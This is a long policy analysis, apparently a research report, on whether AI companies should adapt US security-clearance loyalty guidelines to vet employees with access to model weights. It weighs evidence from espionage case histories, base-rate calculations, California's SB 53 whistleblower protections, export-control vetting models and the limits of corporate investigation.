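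Hardly anyone had studied how people with access to secrets behave, so the firm borrowed from research on cheating students, dangerous drivers, immigrants and employees' commitment to their firms. It sorted the evidence into three levels:

- Level 1 links what investigators collect, such as facts about foreign relatives, directly to security violations.
- Level 2 links those facts to a state of mind that might lead to violations, such as a strong attachment to another country.
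- Level 3 concerns the states of mind themselves and how they affect behaviour, usually in other settings.

The only Level 1 evidence was a set of case histories of caught spies. The firm found no study that tested whether people whose cases raise concerns under any of these guidelines go on to commit more violations.

EASI Consult concluded that empirical support for Guideline A was "largely absent". This matters least for someone who has taken part in espionage or sabotage against the United States, because a government can refuse that person clearance as a matter of policy, without predicting what they will do. The criteria on sympathy and association need more evidence, because they are relevant mainly if sympathisers are more likely to act. The firm found no research showing that they are.

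At Level 3 it relied on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains deliberate acts by the person's intention to commit them. The intention depends on what the person thinks of the act, what people important to them would think, and whether they believe they can do it. Beck and Ajzen, for example, found a correlation of 0.52 between students' intention to be dishonest and their dishonest behaviour (1 would be a perfect match). Knowing people's past behaviour usually improved such predictions only a little. EASI Consult therefore advised adjudicators to look at intentions as well as past acts. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a spy will not admit their intentions to an investigator the way students may in a survey.

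The evidence on foreign ties is somewhat better. Staton, Jackson and Canache surveyed first-generation Latino immigrants who had become US citizens. Those with only US citizenship were more likely than dual citizens to identify as American (73% compared with 60%) and to vote. But a weaker sense of being American is very different from betrayal, and presumably very few of the dual citizens who didn't identify as American were spies. ODNI still relaxed its treatment of dual citizens, after what ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released SEAD 4* (2017) describes as eight years of study.

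Attachment to one country also does not imply detachment from another. Berry and colleagues asked more than 5,000 immigrant teenagers in 13 countries how strongly they identified with their ethnic group and with their new country. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.28 to 0.32 depending on where the teenagers had settled, and was often near zero. Research on trade unions found that workers could be loyal to both their union and their employer while the two cooperated, but felt forced to choose when relations became hostile. The union finding gives some support to ODNI's practice of treating a tie to China differently from a tie to Canada.

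EASI Consult thought it plausible that considering foreign ties helps identify the people most likely to act against US interests, though it had only indirect evidence. Since many people live comfortably with attachments to two countries, it suggested that Guidelines B and C might be mainly useful for finding people whom someone else could force into a conflict between the two. It also recommended a mitigating condition for applicants who had already faced such a conflict and resolved it safely, but Guideline B still doesn't include one.

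### Foreign ties among known spies

The case histories come from a database of American spies that PERSEREC maintains. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, analysed the 209 people in it, who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. (EASI Consult had used her previous edition, from 2008.) These are her figures for the 67 who began in 1990 or later:

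| | Born in the US (44) | Naturalised (23) | All (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign relatives | 9 | 22 | 31 |
| Foreign business or professional connections | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Foreign cultural ties | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Divided loyalties as a motive | 13 | 17 | 30 |

Nearly half of these spies had relatives abroad and more than half had foreign connections, which appears to support Guideline B. But two thirds were born in the United States, close to the 65% that Secrecy News' *The Changing Face* (2008) reported from the previous edition.

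Foreign connections were much rarer among earlier spies, at under 20%. Part of the increase may come from the database now including more cases of export violations, economic espionage and acting as an agent of a foreign government, since such agents almost inevitably have foreign connections. The share of spies with foreign relatives did not rise steadily. It was higher among those who began before 1980 (53%) than among the recent ones (46%).

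The motives also limit what a loyalty test could achieve. Money was the sole or main motive for 25 of the 67, and divided loyalties were for 24. Even if adjudicators had detected every divided loyalty, including minor ones, they would have missed 37 of these people.

Coercion, the danger that made the case of the engineer with parents in Shenzhen so difficult, hardly appears among the motives of known American spies. Herbig found it among the motives of only two people who began spying in the 1980s and two who began later, and it was never the main one. EASI Consult noted that only one of the spies recruited between 1990 and 2007 had been brought in by a relative. This is weak evidence that threats to families are rare, since a person who gives in to a threat may never be caught and one who reports it never becomes a spy. Still, the concern rests more on what foreign governments could do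 than on what they are known to have done to American spies.

In one of Herbig's cases, the foreign ties and the access to secrets belonged to different people. Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwan-born businessman secretly working for China, paid Gregg Bergersen, a Navy veteran at the Pentagon, for information about military sales to Taiwan and let him believe that Taiwan would receive it. Kuo did not need a clearance because Bergersen had one. Bergersen also had a gambling habit and hoped for a lucrative consulting job. An adjudicator who applied Guideline B to Bergersen before he met Kuo might well have found nothing of concern.

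Guideline A would have fitted Walter Kendall Myers much better, but a criterion can describe a spy accurately and still fail if investigators do not discover the relevant fact. Cuban intelligence recruited Myers, who sympathised with the Cuban revolution, and told him to look for work that gave access to secrets. He obtained Secret and then Top Secret clearances at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years.

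### What a list of spies leaves out

To know whether foreign relatives make spying more likely, a researcher would also need to know how many honest people in similar jobs have them. Sex is a simpler example. Of the 67 recent spies, 61 were men, about ten for every woman. But Herbig points out that four times as many men as women hold government and military jobs with access to secrets. If all 67 had held such jobs, men would have been about two and a half times as likely as women to spy, rather than ten times.

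For foreign ties, EASI Consult had a rough comparison sample of 1,084 people whom the government had investigated for clearances. None of them had a significant problem under Guideline A (allegiance), whereas 46% of the 37 people who began spying between 1990 and 2007 had shown allegiance to another country or cause. About 17% of the sample had any issue under Guideline B (foreign influence) and 7.6% had an important one, while around half of the spies had foreign connections.

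These gaps are large, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because Herbig counted ties and the government counted problems. An applicant with a cousin in Dublin would have a foreign relative but probably not a problem. Journalists and prosecutors also investigate an arrested spy's life more thoroughly than anyone investigates an ordinary applicant's.

EASI Consult could not tell whether the spies already had these ties or sympathies when adjudicators cleared them. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor working on cyber defence, was 59 when he met the Chinese graduate student to whom he later passed secrets. He hid their affair by giving her a man's name on his disclosure forms. The database counts him as a spy with a foreign connection, but an adjudicator could not have found that connection before he met her.

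Screening and monitoring also bias the evidence, in opposite directions. If adjudicators refuse the applicants with the most worrying foreign ties, those people never get the chance to spy, and the ties that remain among clearance holders look safer than foreign ties in general. If investigators watch people with foreign ties more closely, they will catch a larger share of the spies among them than among everyone else, which makes foreign ties look riskier than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so researchers cannot simply correct for them.

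The government also did not have the opportunity to screen out everyone on the list. Of the 67 recent offenders, 29 held no clearance when they began offending, though some of those 29 had held one earlier.

EASI Consult recommended comparing caught spies with similar clearance holders who had not spied, using what adjudicators knew about both at the time. It knew of only one study that had matched spies with non-spies, a 2003 dissertation by Thompson, which covered matters such as drugs, debt and crime rather than foreign ties.

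### A calculation for 4,000 employees

Betrayal is so rare that even a criterion that helps predict it can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose an AI company has 4,000 employees, of whom four would steal or leak something important if they could. Its loyalty screen flags three of the four and 10% of the other employees. A second review then upholds the flags on two of those three and on 5% of the people wrongly flagged. These numbers are all assumptions.

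| | Would betray | Would not | Total | Share who would betray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 4 | 3,996 | 4,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the screen | 3 | about 400 | about 403 | 0.7% |
| Still flagged after review | 2 | about 20 | about 22 | 9% |

This is a good screen. A flagged employee is about 27 times as likely to betray the company as an unflagged one. But more than 99% of flagged employees are honest, because there were so many honest employees to begin with.

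A real loyalty screen would probably do worse. At a company with many foreign employees, a question about family abroad might flag 40% of honest staff rather than 10%. The company would then have to examine about 1,600 people to find the same three.

The assumed rate of one employee in a thousand betraying the company may also be too high. According to EASI Consult, Herbig estimated that there were fewer than 50 American spies in any year from 1950 to 2007. Compared with the Pentagon's 308,000 clearances in 1998 alone, that is fewer than one clearance holder in 6,000. Theft from companies may be more common, since some people steal to start a business rather than help a government.

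### Refusing a job or looking closer

If the company refused sensitive roles to everyone the screen flagged, it would turn away about 400 honest people to stop three of the four dishonest ones. Using the flag as a reason to look closer would do much less harm, because an honest person flagged by mistake would face a few hours of review instead of being refused the job. At five hours each, one reviewer could examine all 403 people in about a year.

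The government seems to use foreign ties in much the same way. About 17% of the applicants in EASI Consult's sample had an issue under Guideline B, yet only about 2% of clearance cases now end unfavourably. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that most people with such an issue pass once an adjudicator has considered it.

A second review is useful only if it brings in new information. A reviewer who reads in the same file that an engineer's parents live in Shenzhen will flag her again. To clear 95% of the people wrongly flagged, the reviewer needs facts that distinguish them from thieves, such as whether they have copied files without a reason or hidden a second job. Some of those facts do not exist at the time of hiring. In about a third of the espionage cases that EASI Consult discusses, a critical event, often a bad experience at work, seems to have led the person toward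 spying.

Even after the second review, about 20 of the remaining 22 people are honest. Being in this group is a reason to question someone or temporarily limit what they can copy, but a weak reason to dismiss them.

Extra scrutiny can also create misleading evidence. If the company examines only employees with foreign families, it will find the thieves among them and miss other thieves. After a few years, its records will seem to show that thieves tend to have foreign families. The company could guard against this by giving the same review to some randomly chosen employees who weren't flagged.

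### When the stakes are very high

A company might answer that one theft could do enough damage to justify hundreds of wrong refusals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each betrayal would cost $1 billion and that refusing an honest person costs $1 million, including the harm to that person. Refusing everyone flagged would then prevent $3 billion of losses at a cost of $400 million, so the screen would be well worth using even though nearly everyone it flags is honest.

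However, on the same figures, the company would also break even if it removed 400 people at random and left their posts empty. On average, this would remove 0.4 future thieves and save $400 million. If access is that dangerous, the company should start by giving it to fewer people. The screen does better than random removal only because the example assumes that it catches three out of four thieves, and EASI Consult found no evidence that any of the loyalty guidelines does so.

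Screening may also deter people it never catches. A foreign intelligence service might not send an agent to a company that checks its applicants carefully, and a dishonest applicant might go elsewhere. The calculation leaves these people out, so a screen that flags no thieves could be working as a deterrent or could be useless, and its results would not show which.

Deterrence also justifies some criteria better than others. The expectation of being caught can stop people from lying about a second job, but it can't change whether their mother lives in Shenzhen. A foreign intelligence service that knows the criteria can choose a recruit who meets none of them, or wait and approach someone the company has already hired. Checks at hiring would do little to deter someone who first thinks of spying years later, and half of the recent offenders in Herbig's data were at least 40 when they began.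 The prospect of vetting evidently did not deter Cuban intelligence from sending Myers to look for a government job.

The most practical reply is to screen only the few most sensitive roles. If 100 of the 4,000 employees can copy the model weights, the same screen would wrongly flag about ten employees instead of 400. If thieves were no more common among the 100 than elsewhere, more than 99% of flags would still be wrong. But foreign services presumably concentrate on the people with the best access. If two of the four future thieves were in this group, about 13% of the flagged employees would be future thieves.

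A narrow screen would miss people who work through a colleague. Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's database who held no clearance when they began, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information. The company could, however, skip the first screen for the 100 themselves and give them all the closer review, so that nobody would be singled out for having foreign parents.

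## Rewriting the criteria for a company: loyalty to whom?

Even if a company reviewed only the 100 people who can copy its model weights, its reviewers would need to know what to look for. The government's loyalty guidelines are an obvious place to start. The case for adopting them in company form has six premises:

1. Some of what an AI company holds would be as dangerous to lose as classified secrets.
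2. Divided loyalty is a main way of losing it.
3. The company can name something to which its staff owe loyalty.
4. It can gather the evidence it needs to judge that loyalty.
5. The law allows it to act on what it finds.
6. The gain in security exceeds the cost.

The fourth premise depends on a company's powers of investigation, and the fifth depends on employment law. The other four are more basic, because a company with perfect evidence and no legal limits would still need them to be true.

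### How dangerous the assets are

In June 2026 the US government briefly controlled two commercial AI models as if they were weapons technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and stopped its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

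Officials were evidently worried, but their decision is weak evidence that they were right to be. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know its legal basis. The controls also covered use of the models, which is less dangerous than possession of the weights. A company can monitor its users and cut them off, whereas a thief with the weights can run a private copy and try to remove its safeguards.

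The harm from a theft depends on what the thief takes and what happens next. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) treats theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or loss of property. A stolen model is also worth much less once other developers have released one as good, whereas the name of a secret agent can stay dangerous for decades.

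So the first premise is probably true of a few assets, such as the weights of models that could help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks, and the means of switching off those models' safeguards. It might also be true of some safety test results, since Just Security points out that a test for dangerous biological or cyber abilities can reveal controlled information to whoever runs it. The premise is false of most other things a company keeps confidential, such as the terms of a partnership, even if a competitor would pay a lot for them.

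### How companies lose them

Several known cases involve an employee with ties to another country, including those of Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, whose case has not yet been tried. In an earlier case, in 2019, prosecutors charged two employees of Twitter (now X) with giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. Prosecutors also charged one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, with giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. If that allegation is true, he may have been motivated more by money than by loyalty.

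Outsiders also break into AI companies' systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes three intrusions. In 2023 a hacker took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model, though the company said the hacker had reached only chat channels open to all staff. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival's model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and then reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. In October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had accessed Anthropic channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data consisted of business contacts and basic account records.

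None of these intruders, nor Ding or Alfozan, is known to have reached model weights. Companies do not have to publish most thefts, so the public cases cannot show whether insiders or outsiders take more. They do show that divided loyalty is one route among several, since a company could vet its staff perfectly and still lose its code to someone who never worked there. That weakens the second premise without refuting it, and makes the sixth harder to meet because vetting can prevent only some of the losses.

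### Four things an employee could be loyal to

The government's guidelines require loyalty to the United States. A company could keep that requirement or replace it with loyalty to itself, loyalty to the public, or a specific duty to protect a list of assets. Three hypothetical employees help compare these options. All have access to model weights, and none would steal anything. One is a Chinese citizen on a work visa who hopes that China prospers. Another posts online that the company releases its models recklessly, but reveals nothing confidential. The third, who tests models for dangerous abilities, tells California's Attorney General that the company is ignoring a serious danger.

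| Loyalty to | Foreign employee | Public critic | Employee who reports a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The company | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The public | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A duty to protect listed assets | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the duty allows for lawful reports |

A company might choose the United States because American officials already regard its models as national assets, and because a theft by a hostile government would harm Americans. But the Chinese citizen owes the United States no preference over his own country. The company could ask him only not to harm the United States. He could promise that sincerely, but in practice he would be promising to leave the weights alone, which the company could ask for directly.

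Requiring loyalty to the company avoids the problem of nationality but creates a worse one. If a company adopted Guideline A word for word, "any reason to suspect" an employee's allegiance to it would be enough to raise a concern, and public criticism is an obvious reason. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo was disloyal in the sense that he would not promise to keep quiet about OpenAI, but that is no evidence that he would have copied the company's model weights.

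Some critics are trying to protect the assets. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then also a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after the hacker got in. A manager who confused loyalty with agreement might have taken the title as an insult and rated him less loyal.

Loyalty to the public suits all three employees and fits the reason for vetting, since the public would suffer most if a stolen model helped someone make a weapon. But it works poorly for a fourth employee, who believes that no company should control such powerful technology and that publishing the weights would serve humanity. He is loyal to the public as he understands it, and he is the person the company most needs to keep away from the weights. To exclude him, the company would have to decide what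 the public interest requires, and its commercial interests make it a poor judge of that.

The specific duty handles all four cases. It would forbid an employee to copy, disclose or damage the listed assets, or to disable their protection, without permission, except where the law protects a disclosure. The fourth employee fails if he has tried to leak the weights or told someone he will. His opinions about who should control AI don't count against him.

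This no longer seems to be loyalty, only a promise of the kind that every employee already signs. But part of the government's test already rests on a similar duty, since ODNI's condition on conflicts of interest covers conflicts between a person's wish to help a foreign country and their "obligation to protect" information or technology. A company can still ask who might tempt or force an employee to break that duty, whatever the employee feels about the company or the country.

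The list of assets has to stay short, because if it grows to include everything confidential, the public critic will sooner or later break the duty by mentioning something trivial. The duty also doesn't protect against the company's own leaders. If they decided to hand a dangerous model to a foreign government, an engineer who carried out the order would be following the rules, and only someone willing to report the leaders could stop it.

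### When an employee reports a danger

California's general whistleblower law already restricts what a company can do to the third employee. An employer may not retaliate against an employee who reasonably believes the law has been broken and reports it to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. But the risks that worry AI researchers often don't involve breaking the law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

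SB 53 covers some legal but dangerous activity. It protects certain employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company when they reasonably believe that their company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

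According to the text on FindLaw, the law forbids a covered developer to make, adopt or enforce any policy that prevents or punishes such reports. A loyalty guideline that counted a protected report against the tester would therefore be illegal.

SB 53 also conflicts with the doubt rule. Suppose the company removes the tester's access to model weights a month after her report, and she sues. She has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed her access anyway for legitimate reasons. A government adjudicator can refuse a clearance because some doubt remains, but a company that gave that reason would have almost no defence. It would need a definite fact, preferably one it recorded before her report.

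Without such a record, outsiders may be unable to tell what happened. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Vague loyalty criteria would give a company even more grounds for dismissal that nobody could check.

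The opposite worry is that a thief might file a report to avoid being disciplined. SB 53 does not give that much protection, since even a temporary court order in an employee's favour leaves the company free to discipline them for unrelated conduct. The tester may need to show the Attorney General some test results, but she hardly needs to give anyone a copy of the weights.

The law leaves many people unprotected. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it protects reports of catastrophic risk only from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read this. The group could include everyone who works on information security, or only a safety team. Reporting a danger that threatened 49 people but broke no law would not be protected. AI companies often hire contractors to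 test models, but contractors have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee who sued could win more.

SB 53 doesn't protect employees who criticize their company publicly either, because it doesn't cover reports to the press or on social media. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would also protect people who report weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, which sounds much like Aschenbrenner's concern. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed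 it through the Senate in September, but that it was still pending on 5 November 2026.

A company that wants to trust its vetting should go further than these laws require. It could promise not to hold lawful reports or public criticism against anyone, including contractors, unless the report or criticism reveals one of the listed assets.

### Existing models for vetting foreign staff

The Just Security article makes the fullest public proposal for borrowing the guidelines, and it starts from export law. When a company gives controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Defence and semiconductor firms have long handled this rule with written plans that control who can see what, and the article recommends that AI companies adopt such plans and include vetting in them.

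It proposes three levels of vetting. For most foreign employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. Those who query unreleased models or test models for weapons-related or cyber abilities would face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would judge them by an adapted version of the government's guidelines, "weighing factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference, and financial vulnerability". SL5, a draft security standard for AI companies, also proposes graduated vetting.

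Matching scrutiny to access seems right and follows from the first premise, since only a few assets are dangerous enough to justify intrusive questions. But the article does not explain how to adapt the foreign preference guideline for citizens of other countries, who may properly prefer their own. It also concentrates on foreign employees, because export law does. Most of the recent spies in Herbig's data were born in the United States, and a company that closely vetted only its foreign staff would overlook people like them.

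For the middle level, the article points to a test for "substantive contacts" with certain countries in the rules on arms exports. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, which contains the test, covers foreign companies, foreign governments and international organisations that receive unclassified American military technology, but not American employers. These recipients may share the technology with employees who are nationals of other countries if those employees hold a clearance from the host government. Otherwise, they must screen the employees for substantive contacts and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

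Substantive contacts include regular travel to a restricted country, continuing contact with its nationals, business relationships, a home or salary there, "continued demonstrated allegiance" to it, and any other act that suggests a risk that the employee will pass the technology on. The State Department introduced the test in 2011 because its earlier rules had effectively made foreign companies collect data on their employees' nationalities and birthplaces. Collecting that data conflicted with human rights, privacy and labour laws abroad, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011).

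This is a useful precedent, because an ordinary employer does the screening and nationality alone does not exclude anyone. But the rules presume that an employee with substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, raises a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The engineer who calls her parents in Shenzhen every week would probably meet that description. Guideline B at least lets her cite her life in California in her favor. The State Department's export office, DDTC, has also called the test "a discretionary standard", so two employers could treat the same phone calls differently.

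The Defense Department's reviews of university research focus more on what people have done. Since 2023, when the department selects a basic research proposal on its scientific merit, officials also check the leading researchers' links with countries of concern. They look at foreign recruitment programmes for scientists, funding, patents and affiliations with listed institutions. If they find a problem, they can ask the university to reduce the risk instead of refusing the grant. Most of this information appears in contracts and publications, so reviewers do not have to guess at anyone's feelings. But these officials decide whether to fund a project, and a researcher who loses a grant usually keeps their job.

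### The three guidelines in company form

With the duty to protect listed assets as the object of loyalty, a company could rewrite Guideline A, on allegiance, to ask whether someone has broken such a duty or set about breaking it. It could count against a person that they have:

- stolen, leaked or sabotaged protected assets, at this company or an earlier employer, or tried to;
- helped someone else to do so, or urged a particular person to;
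- disabled a security control or a model's safeguards without permission;
- said seriously that they intend to do any of these things.

The mitigating conditions would be that:

- the company had authorised the act, or the law protects it as a report of danger or wrongdoing;
- the person did not know what the act was for, and stopped and reported it on finding out;
- the act was minor or long ago, and the person has followed the rules since.

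This version drops association, sympathy and everything about overthrowing or influencing governments. An engineer who argues that all developers should publish their weights meets none of the conditions, but one who asks a colleague to post the company's weights online meets the second. The company would miss someone who sympathises with thieves but hasn't acted yet. That may not matter much, since EASI Consult found no research showing that sympathisers are more likely to act.

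Guideline B, on foreign influence, would become a test of outside influence, whether foreign or domestic. The concern is that somebody could force, pay or persuade the employee to break the duty. The disqualifying conditions would be that:

- someone has asked the employee for protected information or access, or offered something in return for it;
- someone is threatening the employee or a person close to them in order to get it;
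- the employee has a close relationship with a person whose job is to obtain such technology for a government or another developer;
- the employee has a large financial interest in another AI developer;
- the employee has hidden a contact or interest that the company's rules required them to declare.

Against these, the employee could show that:

- they refused the request and reported it or the threat promptly;
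- they have sold the interest, or it is too small to affect their judgement;
- they declared the relationship, and the other person has no part in the company's field;
- they cannot reach the assets without a colleague's approval.

The main omission is geography, so relatives' citizenship, property abroad and the strength of someone's roots in the United States no longer matter in themselves. The engineer with parents in Shenzhen raises no concern until someone approaches her. If she reports the approach, the company can limit her access for a while and help her without treating her as a suspect.

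A government adjudicator might call this reckless, because a frightened daughter may report nothing. The objection is fair, but the company would gain little by knowing where her parents live. It could better protect both her and the weights by making sure that no single person can copy the weights, since there would then be less reason to threaten her.

Guideline C, on foreign preference, would become a test of competing work. The company would be concerned if an employee had:

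- worked for a government, another AI developer or their own start-up in the same field without declaring it;
- accepted a job with one of these and kept access to the listed assets without telling the company;
- promised to bring the company's technology to a new employer, an investor or a government recruitment programme.

It could accept as mitigation that:

- the company had approved the work beforehand;
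- the work had nothing to do with the listed assets;
- the employee declared it late, but before anyone asked;
- the employee has given up either the work or the access.

The rewritten criteria drop citizenship, passports, travel and renunciation. Ding would have met the first condition from the time he started at Rongshu. Alfozan's case is less clear. The alleged invitation to join a Saudi AI project was not a request for secrets, so it would not count as outside influence. Whether his agreement to go counted as competing work would depend on how firm it was and whether OpenAI knew.

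The government's text has no equivalent to the mentions of other developers. An engineer who takes Google's methods to another American company may cost Google a fortune, but the methods stay in the country, so the three loyalty guidelines have no reason to cover it. A rival in Palo Alto may be a more likely buyer of a company's secrets than a foreign ministry. The same person can also have ties to both a foreign country and a rival. In February 2026 prosecutors charged two sisters who had worked at Google, and the husband of one of them, with stealing secrets about its Tensor phone processor. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that all three are Iranian nationals and that both sisters had moved to another technology firm. The case is unproven, and a reviewer could have noticed the tie to Iran or the tie to the other firm without learning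 which mattered, if either did.

Criteria about rivals are easy to abuse. Researchers often move between AI companies, and a company could use "loyalty" to frighten them out of looking for another job. The conditions above therefore do not mention interviews, former employers or friends elsewhere in the industry. LawAI notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area both partners in a marriage often work in AI. A rule against living with a competitor's employee would affect many of these couples, though most of them presumably don't share company secrets with each other.

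### What it would cost in recruits

AI companies depend heavily on people whom a nationality-based screen would flag. Just Security cites research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, which found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites figures from MacroPolo, another think tank, showing that 38% of researchers who published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and at other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The first figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and neither gives the share at any particular company. Even so, a company that deterred a large fraction of these people would struggle to replace them.

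The best evidence of how such people react to suspicion comes from universities. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics, often for failing to disclose ties to China. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in the programme's last months and just after it ended. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An earlier survey of 1,949 scientists, by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, also included scientists who were not of Chinese descent. About half of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with about 12% of the others.

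These surveys do not show how many people would refuse a job because of company vetting. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to reply, people can think about leaving without doing so, and a prosecutor is more alarming than an employer's questionnaire. The surveys are better evidence of resentment. People who think officials suspect them because of their ancestry may come to distrust the whole process, and a company needs its Chinese staff to trust it enough to report an approach from a foreign intelligence service.

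The gain is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the company would do otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body that includes several leading developers, recommends measures against insiders that don't use loyalty criteria. These include giving people only the access they need, requiring two or more administrators to approve critical actions, and logging user activity to detect anything unusual. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights. If copying them requires approval from a second employee, chosen at random, the chance that both are thieves is about one in a million. In practice the protection would be weaker, since a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it and a foreign service could recruit two people. But the rule applies to everyone equally and doesn't exclude honest people.

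Access controls also slow down research. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense, according to The Indian Express. A company in that position may be tempted to vet a few hundred foreign employees instead of rebuilding its systems. That would burden those employees for the sake of the company's speed, and would probably protect the company less than rebuilding would.

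The sixth premise therefore looks false for a loyalty screen of the whole workforce, but plausible for a review of the few people who can still do great damage after the company has restricted access. A company that already reviews everyone in its most sensitive roles, on the basis of what they have done, would also have a better argument against a ban on foreign employees' access to frontier models. Just Security cites a report that administration officials had considered a total ban. In November 2026 the campaign group Humans First called foreign nationals at AI companies a security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

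## What government investigators can find that a company cannot

The rewritten criteria leave out an employee's parents and passport, but a company would still have to learn whether she has a second job or whether somebody has offered her money for the model weights. The fourth premise of the case for company vetting is that a company can gather this kind of evidence. A federal investigator can look up what police forces, banks, border officers and intelligence agencies already know about a person. A company can search its own records and pay a firm to check court and credit files, but it has to ask the employee about most other things.

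### What each can draw on

Most federal sources depend on legal powers that a private employer does not have:

| Federal source | Legal basis | A company's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | The Security Clearance Information Act of 1985 makes police and courts supply them | Court searches and background reports, with the employee's consent |
| Counterintelligence files | The National Security Act of 1947 and Executive Order 12333 let agencies collect and share them | None, unless an agency warns the company |
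| Reports of suspicious financial activity | The Bank Secrecy Act makes banks file them | Credit reports and sanctions lists |
| Foreign travel data | Immigration law makes airlines report international passengers, and Executive Order 12968 makes applicants consent to searches of travel records | The employee's account, leave requests and log-in locations |
| Interviews with the applicant and others | Executive Orders 10450 and 12968 | Interviews with the applicant and with referees who agree to talk |
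| Polygraphs, at some agencies | ODNI policy and each agency's rules | Largely unavailable to private employers |
| Written answers | The false statements law allows up to five years in prison for a deliberate lie | A company questionnaire, with dismissal as the usual penalty |
| Continuous vetting | Executive Order 13467, as amended | Repeated background reports and monitoring of company systems |

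Few applicants go through all of this. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains that each position has a tier, which determines what data investigators collect.

The gap between what the government and a company can find is smallest for crime. A background-check firm can search the courts in every county where an applicant says they have lived, and will find most convictions there. It may miss a conviction in a county the applicant did not mention, but the FBI's fingerprint records might reveal it.

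The government's advantage over a company is much larger for financial information. A credit report shows what someone owes but not who is paying them, so a well-paid spy with no debts may look better on one than an honest colleague with hospital bills. A bank that notices suspicious payments must report them to the Treasury and may not tell the customer, so the customer's employer is not told either.

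Federal investigators also have an advantage because lying to them can be a crime. When Google's investigator asked Linwei Ding whether he had another job, Ding said no and the investigator closed the case. If an FBI agent had asked, the same answer could have been a separate crime. The threat of prosecution does not make everyone honest. Benjamin Bishop disguised his Chinese girlfriend's identity on his disclosure forms despite it. But prosecutors who cannot prove espionage can still charge a lie they can prove.

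A company may not know who is really applying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". The government issues visas, passports and Social Security numbers, so it can compare an applicant's story with its own files. Employers can use a federal service called E-Verify to check that a new employee's details match those of a real person who is allowed to work in the United States, but it is much less effective at detecting when those details belong to somebody else.

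### Where a company sees more

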